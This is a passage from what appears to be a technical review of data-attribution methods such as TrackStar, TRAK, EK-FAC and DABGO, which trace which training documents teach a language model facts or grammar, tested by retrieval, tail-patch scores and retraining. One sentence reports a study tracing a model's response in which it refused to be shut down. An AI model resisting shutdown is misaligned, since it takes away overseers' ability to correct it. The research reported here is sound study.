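TracIn also did best when it used only the gradients of the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector at the start of the model. This surprised Akyürek and colleagues, because most earlier work had used the last layer. Part of the explanation may be simple. A token's row in the table gets a gradient only if the token occurs in the text, so comparing two texts comes down to a sum over the tokens they share:

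$$\sum_{t\,\in\, z\cap q} g_t(z)\cdot g_t(q),$$

where $g_t(z)$ is the gradient for token $t$ in text $z$. This resembles BM25, except that the weights come from gradients that have passed back through the whole model and so reflect the context. In FTRACE-TREX, questions and sentences usually share names, which gives any method that looks for shared words a head start.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) offers another reason. In later layers, different training examples often push the same parameters in opposite directions. These pushes cancel out, so scores based on those layers overestimate influence. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute this in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They added noise to eight language datasets, removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores at each layer, and retrained. The amount of cancellation did not reliably predict which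 layer worked best, and the middle attention layers, where a model combines information from different words, did better than the embedding layer. But they were looking for harmful training examples, and the best layer for tracing facts may be different.

### Taking away the shared words

Jiao and colleagues argue that BM25 succeeds because of the overlap in wording, and they built a test that removes this overlap. They fine-tuned models on short factual statements. For each of 20 chosen answers, they had altered half of the statements, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. One altered statement said that caciocavallo, a cheese, was created in Canada. A model might then also answer Canada when asked where Pietro Ferrero died, a fact they had kept out of training. The methods had to find the training examples with the same substitution.

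Gradient methods now did better than BM25. With Llama 3.1-8B, the cosine between gradients placed 63% of the altered examples in the top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. Embedding similarity also reached 63%, so the advantage did not depend on gradients. The methods were tracing a habit of writing "Canada" for "Italy" rather than the source of a fact, since a sentence about cheese contains no information about Ferrero's death.

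Sindlinger and colleagues tested only real facts, using the 52 and 261 facts that their models had lost when retrained without certain sentences. At most 35% of the ten most influential sentences named both halves of the fact, and at most 26% did for Wikipedia. Most of the others named only one half, such as Paris without France. These percentages may understate how well the method works, because the score counts every single mention as a miss. Some of those sentences may have helped to teach the fact, since the sentences removed before retraining included single mentions of rarer names.

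### FakeWiki

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tried to make word matching harder while keeping the source of each fact known. Their benchmark, FakeWiki, consists of 3,537 Wikipedia-style articles about people, places, events and concepts that do not exist. Language models wrote the articles, along with three kinds of variant:

- *Paraphrases* keep the facts and change the wording.
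- *Retro-generated variants* start from the answers to the test questions and put them in a new context.
- *Anti-documents* keep the topic, the name and much of the wording, but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the questions.

Li and colleagues continued pretraining nine open models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and variants. They asked the models five short questions about each article, using questions that had not appeared in the training text. They also disguised the questions by swapping words for unrelated ones, adding a role-play scenario, surrounding the question with irrelevant text, or asking indirectly. A method succeeds if its top ten documents include the source article or a variant that preserves the facts, but anti-documents do not count.

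Li and colleagues compared eleven text-search methods with two methods of their own. SteerFuse combines a text search with a comparison between the model's average internal vector for a document and its output vectors for the words of the answer. ScoringModel is a small neural network that learns to match answers with their sources. They trained it on 80% of the articles, with anti-documents among the wrong options, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the success rate in per cent, averaged over the nine models.

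| Question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words swapped | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

ScoringModel beat the best text search in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question type, even though Li and colleagues picked the best of the eleven searches separately for each combination. But ScoringModel was trained on thousands of articles of the same kind, labelled with the answers, and no such labels exist for an ordinary pretraining corpus. Every method did badly on indirect questions, which may be closer to how people come across a fact in a model's output.

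The comparison also leaves out BM25 and all gradient methods. The only pure word-matching method, MinHash, scored below 1% everywhere. It measures the share of word sequences that two texts have in common, which is always tiny when one is a short answer and the other a whole article. BM25 gives high weight to rare invented names, so it would have been a much better test of whether FakeWiki prevents word matching.

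The model's internal vectors added less than they appear to in the table. SteerFuse, which combines them with text search, scored only 2 points higher than the better of the two alone, and about 96% of the gain from combining them came from the text search. The internal vectors contributed more on questions with swapped words, about 7.5 points.

Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer, but does not prove that the document caused it. One could test how much ScoringModel depends on what the language model learned by giving it the same answers with internal vectors from a copy of the language model that never trained on FakeWiki. If ScoringModel still found the right articles, it would be good at finding documents that state a fact, but it would not be tracing where the language model learned that fact.

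## Can a fact be traced through an entire pretraining corpus?

Most tests of fact tracing rank a few hundred or a few thousand texts per question, but C4, a public collection of English web pages, contains 365 million documents. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradient of each document contains about 8 billion numbers, so storing the gradients for all of C4 would take about 12 million terabytes. Computing them takes roughly as much work as training on all of C4 once, and a researcher who doesn't store them has to recompute them for every new batch of questions.

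### A few questions and part of the corpus

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Earlier work had applied them to models with up to 300 million. The paper used EK-FAC to make the Hessian manageable. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates that part with two tables of a million entries each. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other records how the gradients at its outputs vary together. The method then corrects the scale of each resulting direction.

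Computing the gradients of the training texts remained a problem, and Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce it. The first was to examine only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This takes little compute, but it misses influential texts that are related in meaning but use different words. The second was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many questions at the same time, after compressing the questions' gradients so that hundreds fit in memory. They scanned at least 10 million passages this way, still only a fraction of the corpus.

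The model's answers seem to draw on a great many passages. On the researchers' scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the model's answer by about 2.7. For the eight questions they plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1. But a stronger source could be in the part of the corpus they did not search.

### How TrackStar compares documents

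Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all of C4 for thousands of questions. They had trained their own 8-billion-parameter model on nothing else, so they knew every document it had seen. Their method, TrackStar, reduces the gradient of each text $z$ to a much shorter list of numbers,

$$G(z)=R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt V},$$

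and scores a document $z$ for a question $q$ by the cosine between the two lists:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}.$$

The calculation has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, $\nabla L(z)$. Every token of a training document counts, but for a question only the tokens of the answer do.
2. Divide each entry by $\sqrt V$, the typical size of that parameter's gradient.
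3. Multiply by a random matrix $P$, which compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers.
4. Multiply by $R^{-1/2}$, which damps directions that many texts share.
5. Divide by the length of the result, so that the comparison depends only on direction.

Dividing by $\sqrt V$ stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating every comparison. Suppose two parameters have gradients of typical sizes 100 and 1. The question's gradient is (100, 2), an irrelevant document's is (100, −1) and a relevant document's is (50, 2). Without the division, the irrelevant document's dot product with the question is 9,998 and the relevant document's is 5,004, so the irrelevant document scores higher. After the division, the products are −1 and 4.5, so the relevant document scores higher. The optimiser that trained the model already tracks the values in $V$, so they take no extra work to obtain.

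Random projection makes the gradients small enough to store. Each of the 65,536 numbers is a random weighted sum of many gradient entries, and the random errors largely cancel when comparing two compressed gradients. A single projection matrix would need billions of columns, so Chang and colleagues arrange the gradients of a group of layers as a table and multiply it on both sides by small random matrices, which shrinks it to 64 rows and 64 columns. Sixteen such tables give 65,536 numbers.

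Some error remains. With an ordinary random projection of this size, two unrelated gradients would typically have a cosine of about 0.004 instead of 0, and the highest cosine among 365 million unrelated documents would reach about 0.02 by chance. Projecting to more numbers would make such false matches rarer, and the results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at 65,536. Chang and colleagues stopped there because of memory, as the index of C4 takes up 87 terabytes at this size.

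The matrix $R$ stands in for the Hessian. It records which entries of the compressed gradients tend to be large, and which tend to be large together. Earlier methods calculated it from the training documents alone, but Chang and colleagues mix in a second matrix, calculated from the questions:

$$R=\lambda R_{\text{questions}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{documents}}.$$

They did this because all questions of one type share a form, such as "... was born in the city of:", and part of each question's gradient reflects the form instead of the fact. Suppose a gradient has one entry for the form and one for the fact, and the question's gradient is (3, 1). A document with the same form and a different fact has (3, −1), and a document that states the right fact in ordinary prose has (0, 1). Their cosines with the question's gradient are 0.8 and 0.32, so the wrong document ranks higher. If the form entry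 has size 3 in all the questions and the fact entry has size 1, the correction divides the first entry of every gradient by 3. The cosines become 0 and 0.71, so the right document ranks higher.

Using the questions' matrix alone would inflate whatever is rare in the questions. Chang and colleagues therefore choose $\lambda$ so that the correction damps only the 1,000 or so strongest directions in the questions.

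### Stating a fact and moving the model

The first test used 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with an average of 2.5 sentences stating each fact. Chang and colleagues scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which measures how high it ranks the first sentence that states the fact, and by its *tail-patch score*, which measures how much the retrieved sentences affect the model. To calculate the tail-patch score, they started from the finished model, took one more training step on a single retrieved sentence, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They did this separately for each of the top ten sentences and averaged the changes.

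The table gives tail-patch scores in percentage points. Gecko is a text-embedding model that compares texts by meaning. Like BM25, it does not use the model under study.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | +0.52 |
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41 |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31 |
| Compressed gradients, no corrections | 0.064 | +0.35 |
| Unit length | 0.266 | +0.65 |
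| Unit length and $\sqrt V$ | 0.300 | +0.71 |
| Unit length and $R$ from documents | 0.290 | +0.85 |
| Unit length, $\sqrt V$ and $R$ from documents | 0.295 | +0.87 |
| TrackStar (all corrections, mixed $R$) | 0.365 | +0.90 |

Scaling gradients to unit length makes the largest difference, because otherwise texts with large gradients dominate the ranking. The other two corrections overlap, since both estimate curvature from the typical size of gradients, and using both is hardly better than using one. Mixing the questions into $R$ raises the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365 but barely changes the tail-patch score, so it mainly helps TrackStar find sentences that state the fact.

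Such corrections can also make results worse. *Explaining TrackStar from Right to Left* tests them on a small network for handwritten digits and measures how often a training image of the same digit outranks one of a different digit. Dividing by $\sqrt V$ lowered this rate from 100% to 95.4% on clean images, but raised it from 72.8% to 95.4% after large, meaningless features were added. Damping common directions helps only if what the texts share is irrelevant to the question.

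Accuracy also depends on how many sentences a method has to search. TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, achieved a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when picking out the right sentences from about 300 others, but only 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million. Chang and colleagues attribute this drop to TRAK not scaling its gradients to unit length and applying a confidence factor to whole texts instead of single tokens.

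Even with all its corrections, TrackStar is much worse than BM25 at finding sentences that state the fact. Yet the sentences it finds raise the probability of the right answer about twice as much as BM25's do, and more than sentences known to state the fact. The same pattern appears when only the top sentence is used instead of an average over ten, with scores of +1.90 for TrackStar, +0.81 for BM25 and +0.89 for a sentence known to state the fact. Two rewordings of the questions also gave the same pattern.

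However, the candidates in this test were Wikipedia sentences, while the model was trained on C4. The scores therefore show which sentences would influence the model, not which ones it learned from. The second test ranked all 365 million documents in C4 for the same facts. A separate language model classified documents by whether they stated a fact, and a manual check found that 13% of its positive labels and 11% of its negative labels were wrong.

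| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a fact-stating document in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| TrackStar without $R$ or unit length | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| TrackStar without $R$ | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 |

TrackStar finds a document that states the fact for half the facts, which is impressive in a collection of this size for a method that never compares words directly. But BM25 is the better choice for this task, because it does far better and needs no 87-terabyte index. TrackStar is useful for finding documents that influence the model, which the two tests show are often not the ones that state the fact.

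### What one more training step can show

The tail-patch score favours gradient methods by design. As in TracIn, the effect of a small training step depends on the product of the document's gradient and the query's gradient, which is close to what TrackStar calculates. BM25 does not use gradients, so its documents predictably change the model's predictions less.

Scaling gradients to unit length surprisingly improves the score, even though a document with a larger gradient should move the model further. Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise. The optimiser may also contribute, because in its usual form it caps the size of each update, so a document with a very large gradient does not move the model in proportion.

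The tail-patch score also measures a document's effect at the end of training, after the model has gone through C4 twice. Because of saturation, another training step on a document that taught the model a fact early on may change little. A low score therefore does not show that the document played no part in teaching the fact.

Splitting the Wikipedia results by whether the model already knew the fact supports this reading. For facts the model already got right, TrackStar's sentences raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much as the known fact-stating sentences did (0.69 against 0.32 points). For facts it got wrong, and so still had to learn, the ratio was only 1.3 (1.42 against 1.10). TrackStar's lead over BM25 hardly differed between the two groups, perhaps because most of BM25's top ten sentences cannot state the fact when only two or three sentences do.

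*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the same distinction about choosing training data: the examples that influenced a model most in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues use as a substitute for retraining, measures the effect of training on a document next.

### What the influential documents contain

Chang and colleagues grouped TrackStar's top ten documents from C4 by content. For facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the corpus, nearly 40% of the documents state the fact, and another 40% contain at least part of one of the two names in it. Across all facts, 62% of the documents contain at least part of the answer.

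Many of the documents that don't state the fact seem to support a guess at it. When the question is where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top document is about another Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian human rights. A model that knows nothing about Shumye could still learn from such pages that the name is Ethiopian and guess the capital. Such partial matches are more common for rare facts. Other documents express the same relation but mention neither name. When the question is whom Disneyland is named after, the top document is about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw.

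Sometimes the fact can be inferred from the document. The top result for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema gives his birthplace as Amsterdam, from which a reader would guess Dutch. Documents may also make a common answer more likely in general, such as "English" for any question about a language.

Some results are unrelated to the fact being traced. For the city where Cadillac was formed, the top document advertises a podcast about comics. Chang and colleagues suspect that long or repetitive pages can rank high because many slightly relevant passages add up. They also found fewer documents stating the fact when the fact was among the most frequent, possibly because of saturation.

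These explanations are plausible, but they come from reading the documents. Chang and colleagues say it is unclear why a partial match sometimes ranks above a document that states the fact. About one in nine of the negative verdicts in the manual check was wrong, so some of the supposed partial matches do state the fact.

The gap narrows as models improve. TrackStar ranked sentences that state the fact higher for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, and higher late in training than early. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that better models rely more on texts that state a fact and less on guesses from names and common answers. Grosse and colleagues saw a similar shift when they traced a response in which a model refused to be shut down. The most influential passages for their smallest model only shared words with the response, such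 as "continue" and "existing", while those for the largest shared its theme.

Another possible reason for the narrowing is that a better model represents the meaning of a text more precisely, which would make its gradients easier to match even if it learned its facts from the same documents as a weaker one. Neither study separates the two explanations. The gap remains wide in the largest model Chang and colleagues tested.

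### Where wrong answers come from

The 8-billion-parameter model got 1,592 of the 5,415 facts wrong. Chang and colleagues ran the same search on these wrong answers, looking for the documents that favoured them. For 28.5% of the answers, at least one of the top ten documents stated the "wrong" fact.

Many of these answers were defensible, and in those cases tracing exposed a fault in the test. The model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the answer key had "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom where the key had Australia, and both countries have a Victoria Park.

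Misinformation in the corpus does not seem to explain most of the errors. Only 7.1% of the documents retrieved for wrong answers stated the wrong answer, while a much larger share matched it in part, which suggests that the model was guessing. For example, the model gave English instead of French as the language of *Présent*, and one of the top documents repeated the sentence "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" many times. Deleting that page would probably not help, because the model would still lack the right fact and many other pages could support "English".

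### Tracing in reverse

TrackStar computes a gradient for every training document and compares it with the gradient of the question. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, work in the opposite direction. They train the finished model briefly on its own output and see which training documents are affected. The method, called DABGO, has three steps:

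1. Starting from the finished model, take ten training steps that make the output more likely. From the same starting point, take ten steps that make it less likely.
2. Compute the loss of every training text under both of the resulting models.
3. Rank the training texts by the absolute difference between the two losses.

This works because influence is roughly symmetrical. If the steps are small, the difference for a training text $z$ and an output $q$ is approximately proportional to

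$$\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(q),$$

where $F$ is a diagonal matrix of average squared gradients that DABGO uses to scale its steps. This is the influence function with $F$ in place of the Hessian. Exchanging $z$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged, so one can train on the output instead of on each document. The search then needs no gradients for individual documents and no index. But it does need two passes over the corpus for every output, so Berdoz and colleagues consider it impractical for corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens.

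They tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on 2 million tokens of old books. Their version of the tail-patch score takes one step on all the top documents together and measures the percentage change, in either direction, in the probability of a generated passage. With ten documents, the scores were as follows.

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
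|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 8.8 | 50.0 |
| BM25 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| TrackStar | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| DABGO | 77.7 | 355.1 |

DABGO leads in both columns, although BM25 did better on Wikipedia with only the top document (159.1 against 133.8). The test suits DABGO unusually well because the method and the score use nearly the same quantity. DABGO selects documents whose loss changes most after training on the output, and the score measures how much the output changes after training on those documents. Both ignore the direction of the change, so a document that makes the output less likely counts as a success.

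TrackStar's near-random scores are hard to reconcile with its results on C4. Berdoz and colleagues used far smaller models, traced whole passages, and left out the correction for questions of the same form, but these differences don't obviously explain why the method should do no better than chance. For four passages from the books model, they also retrained without each method's top documents, and removing DABGO's choices raised the loss most. This is better evidence than the table, but it comes from a tiny corpus and concerns literary style rather than facts.

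### Smaller indexes and better tools

Reading a method's stored index can take longer than the calculation itself. Li and colleagues, who developed LoRIF, found in one test of an earlier method that loading stored gradients took 96% of the time needed to answer a batch of questions. LoRIF stores one column and one row whose product approximates each compressed table of gradients, so a 64-by-64 table takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. The approximation loses some detail, but the saved space allows for larger tables, which improved the results more than storing extra columns and rows did.

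On the largest model tested, LoRIF's tail-patch scores were up to 2.2 times those of the earlier method, and it used less storage. But it searched only about 1% as many fine-tuning examples as there are documents in C4.

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a one-bit method that reduces the storage for one GPT-2 gradient from 162 megabytes to 384 kilobytes and predicts the effects of retraining almost as well as the uncompressed version. TrackStar stores less, about 256 kilobytes for each document in C4. At 96 kilobytes per gradient, the one-bit method still beat other compression methods that used 16 times the space. An index of C4 at that size would take up about 35 terabytes.

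Some developers do not try to estimate influence at this scale. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead retrieves the training passages whose internal representations most resemble those of the model's output, and presents this as a scalable proxy for influence, not as a causal account.

TrackStar also gives up accuracy for scale, and two software projects have measured how much. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) released the first open-source version of TrackStar in *Bergson*. They fine-tuned 400 copies of GPT-2 on subsets of Wikipedia text and calculated each method's linear datamodeling score. TrackStar scored 0.18, and EK-FAC without compressed gradients scored 0.26. SOURCE, which approximates the course of training from a few checkpoints, scored 0.39, and MAGIC, which differentiates through every training step, scored 0.98. They advise users to choose the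 method closest to MAGIC that their compute allows, but recommend TrackStar for the largest datasets.

The other project is dattri-LLM, from Liu and colleagues. It records the gradients of individual examples during an ordinary training run, without changes to the training code. It also avoids constructing large gradients in full where it can. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the gradient of one text has 16.8 million entries. The same gradient can be computed exactly from the layer's inputs and output gradients at each token, which total about 1 million numbers for a text of 128 tokens. For each operation, the library uses whichever form it estimates will need less computation. On average it ran 3.2 times as fast as the best competing library.

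Liu and colleagues also tested how well several methods predict the effect of leaving out a single text. They trained three existing models a little further on 512 short texts, repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different text each time, and compared the changes in loss with each method's scores. AdamW-influence follows the effect of each example through the later training steps. The version in the table uses a random sample of gradient entries to save memory.

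| Model | TrackStar | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 (7 billion) | 0.37 | 0.63 |

For OLMo 3, AdamW-influence was also faster than TrackStar, taking 170 seconds rather than 368 for 64 test texts. But AdamW-influence needs a record of the training run, and these runs had only 16 steps, compared with 187,000 for the model Chang and colleagues trained.

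## Does removing the traced documents make a model lose the fact?

To find out whether a model would have learned a fact without the traced sentences, researchers have to remove those sentences, retrain the model and ask it about the fact again. A retrieval test only shows whether a method finds sentences that state the fact, and the tail-patch score only shows whether one more training step on a sentence would strengthen the model's answer.

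Retraining the model without the traced documents is a stronger test. If the model loses the fact, the removed texts mattered, at least in combination. They may have contributed even if it keeps the fact, because other texts can take their place. Retraining on the full data also changes some answers, so the model should be compared with others retrained that way. Removing documents can also damage a general skill, such as naming birthplaces, so the test should check whether the model has lost many other facts too.

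### TRAK and the first removal test

Park and colleagues ran such a test with TRAK, their own method. TRAK works with the log-odds of the right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and treats them as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values. This turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long had a good formula for the effect of leaving an example out of a logistic regression. The method has five steps:

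1. Compute the gradient of the log-odds for the question and for every training example.
2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which gives $\phi(q)$ for the question and $\phi_i$ for training example $i$.
3. Score each training example with the formula below.
4. Repeat this with several models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average the results.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the assumption that most examples do not matter.

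The score in step 3 is

$$\tau_i=\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the table of all the $\phi_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for training example $i$. The inverse matrix in the middle does the work of the inverse Hessian in an influence function. On an image task with two classes, leaving it out cut TRAK's linear datamodeling score from 0.499 to 0.056. The factor $1-p_i$ lowers the scores of examples that the model already fits well.

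For the test on facts, Park and colleagues fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on FTRACE-TREX, a set of Wikipedia sentences with marked facts. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 at finding sentences that state a fact, which was worse than BM25 (0.77) but far better than TracIn (0.09). The researchers then took 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, removed training examples chosen in three ways, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the rest. They averaged the results over eight models.

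| Removed examples | Number removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's top 500 for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's top 500 for each fact | 18,146 | 10% |
| All examples labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

The labelled set is much smaller than TRAK's, so that comparison is uneven. But BM25's set is slightly larger than TRAK's, and removing it had less than a third of the effect. Park and colleagues conclude that finding a text that supports a statement is a different task from finding the data that caused a model to make it.

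The same pattern appeared in a model that matches images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs with the highest TRAK scores lowered the similarity between a test image and its caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 most similar pairs lowered it by only 0.11.

### The same test with equal budgets

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on facts in October 2026, with the same dataset and the same type of model but stricter controls. Fine-tuning on the 1.56 million examples raised the model's accuracy from 10.7% to 33.7%. From the 8,437 newly learned facts, they randomly chose 50 that the model already answered correctly halfway through training, which excludes facts it got right only at the end by luck. The dataset labels 11,522 training examples as stating one of these 50 facts.

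Each attribution method ranked the whole training set for every fact. For each method, Yu and colleagues cycled through the 50 facts, removing the next example on each fact's list until they had removed 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522 examples. They then fine-tuned the pretrained model again on each reduced training set with eight new random seeds, and did the same with the full training set as a control.

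The table gives the fall in accuracy relative to the control, in percentage points. "Log-odds" marks versions without the factor $1-p$. For the largest removal, the last two columns give the average share of a fact's labelled examples that the removed set contained, and the fall in accuracy on 5,797 other facts with the same relations, such as "was born in".

| Examples chosen by | 2,000 removed | 5,000 removed | 11,522 removed | Labelled examples removed | Fall on related facts |
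|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 9 | 10 | 8 | 13% | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 13 | 28 | 40 | 24% | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC | 13 | 25 | 30 | 17% | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 18 | 28 | 44 | 27% | 15.3 |
| Plain gradient comparison | 3 | 7 | 7 | 8% | 3.1 |
| Plain gradient comparison, log-odds | 8 | 22 | 22 | 17% | 8.4 |
| BM25 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 76% | 2.4 |
| Labels in the dataset | 4 | 4 | 9 | 100% | 1.1 |

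Models retrained on the full data answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly. When retrained without any of the labelled examples, they still answered about 77% correctly, a loss of four or five facts. Removing the examples selected by EK-FAC with log-odds reduced the number of correct answers by about 22, even though those examples included only about a quarter of the labelled ones.

The figures for BM25 and the labels are less certain than the others, because they come from three seeds at the largest removal and one or two at the smaller ones. At the largest removal, the standard error is 5 points for BM25 and 3 for the labels, so the difference between them could be chance. The gap between either of them and the best gradient methods is too large to be chance.

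### Why TRAK did so much worse the second time

Removing the documents chosen by the published version of TRAK lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 34% in 2023 but by only 8 points in 2026. Part of the difference comes from the baseline. Park and colleagues counted the accuracy before removal as 100%, whereas the control models of Yu and colleagues lost 14 points from a change of seed alone. In 2023, removing the documents BM25 chose lowered accuracy by 10% in total, so the change of seed cannot have accounted for much more than that unless the removal itself improved accuracy. TRAK's effect in 2023 was therefore still well over 20 points.

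The larger number of removed examples probably doesn't explain the difference either, since in 2026 TRAK's effect did not grow between 2,000 and 11,522 removals. Different facts and a different choice of scored tokens may have contributed. The most plausible cause is that Yu and colleagues used one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten, each trained on a random part of the data.

Averaging may matter so much because of the factor $1-p$, which is close to zero when a model has memorised an example it was trained on. In a separate test by Yu and colleagues with invented functions, the factor was below 0.01 for the documents that taught a fact and around 0.2 for irrelevant look-alikes, so it favoured the look-alikes by more than twenty to one. TRAK averages over models trained on random subsets of the data, and some of those models were not trained on the example, so the average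 factor should stay well above zero.

This would also reconcile two conflicting findings about the factor. Park and colleagues found that it helped on their two-class image task, where dropping it lowered the linear datamodeling score from 0.499 to 0.391. Yu and colleagues found that dropping it raised TRAK's effect on the 50 facts from 8 points to 40. Running TRAK on FTRACE-TREX with ten models, with and without the factor, would settle the matter.

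### How a fact survives without the sentences that state it

One explanation is that mT5 had already partly learned some of these facts from Wikipedia in pretraining, and fine-tuning only taught it how to produce the answers. Removing the labelled examples for one fact would then matter little, because thousands of other examples teach the same skill.

The labels also miss texts from which a model could infer a fact, and texts that teach it a pattern in the language. Park and colleagues suggest that a model could use "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" to work out that a person from Korea is Korean.

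The last column of the table supports the idea that patterns matter. The removals that lowered accuracy most on the 50 facts also lowered it on other facts with the same relations, by up to 15 points, while accuracy on facts with different relations fell by at most 4. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the top-ranked examples teach the model how to answer a type of question. Those examples cannot explain the whole effect, since accuracy on the 50 facts fell about three times as much as on the related ones.

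Removing all the labelled examples caused a drop of only 9 points, so the labelled examples in EK-FAC's selection cannot alone account for its effect. The damage must come mostly from losing the unlabelled examples, or from losing both kinds at once. Yu and colleagues did not separate these possibilities, but removing only the unlabelled examples in EK-FAC's selection could do so.

### Grammar and facts in models trained from scratch

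Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge. Their November 2026 study covers grammar as well as facts. For each of four grammatical patterns, they used a parser to find the sentences that contain it, then trained one model with those sentences and one without. They tested whether each model gave a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".

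The table shows two of the patterns, in models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, alongside the results for facts. The facts are limited to those whose two halves occur together at least ten times in the corpus, and for each fact a model has to answer all three of the test's wordings correctly.

| Tested knowledge | Full corpus | Relevant sentences removed | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words like "anymore" that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 50% |
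| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 50% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 0.1% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 0.04% |

For three of the four grammatical patterns, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to about chance or below. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some examples of the fourth, which covers sentences such as "There are few cars". Accuracy on facts fell by less than a fifth, even though these models had no earlier training. Pretraining on the same facts therefore can't be the only reason mT5 retained them.

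The small fall is the net result of many losses and gains. The retrained models lost 52 and 261 facts, but the table shows net losses of only about 22 and 103, so the models must also have gained about 30 and nearly 160. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to less competition between answers. For example, with "Warsaw" gone from the training text, the model may be more likely to choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

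Some of these changes are probably variation between training runs, since the two runs also used the data in different orders. Yu and colleagues found that changing only the seed made one in seven facts disappear. A second model trained on the full corpus would show how many of the losses were unrelated to the removed sentences.

### Do influence scores find the removed sentences?

Sindlinger and colleagues then tested whether three gradient methods could find the sentences that they had removed. They scored each training sentence $z$ by the difference between its influence on the correct test sentence $s^+$ and on the wrong one $s^-$:

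$$\Delta I(z)=I(z,s^+)-I(z,s^-).$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two test sentences share. A training sentence about boys who get hurt should influence both about equally, while one that contains "himself" should favour the first.

For the largest model, up to 86% of the best gradient method's top ten results had the right pattern when the pattern was "there are few". The figure was at most 51% for negation and for "which" questions, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, presumably because subtracting one score from the other leaves only the word that differs, so searching for "himself" is enough. BM25 matched the best gradient method on "which" questions and did worse on negation and "there are few".

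Many of the remaining sentences contained part of the pattern. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links "his" to "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some sentences expressed the right relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany, and others expressed it without mentioning either half.

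The search covered a random sample of five million sentences plus all the removed sentences for the given fact. This made the right sentences easier to find than in the full corpus, so an unusually hard search does not explain the low scores for facts.

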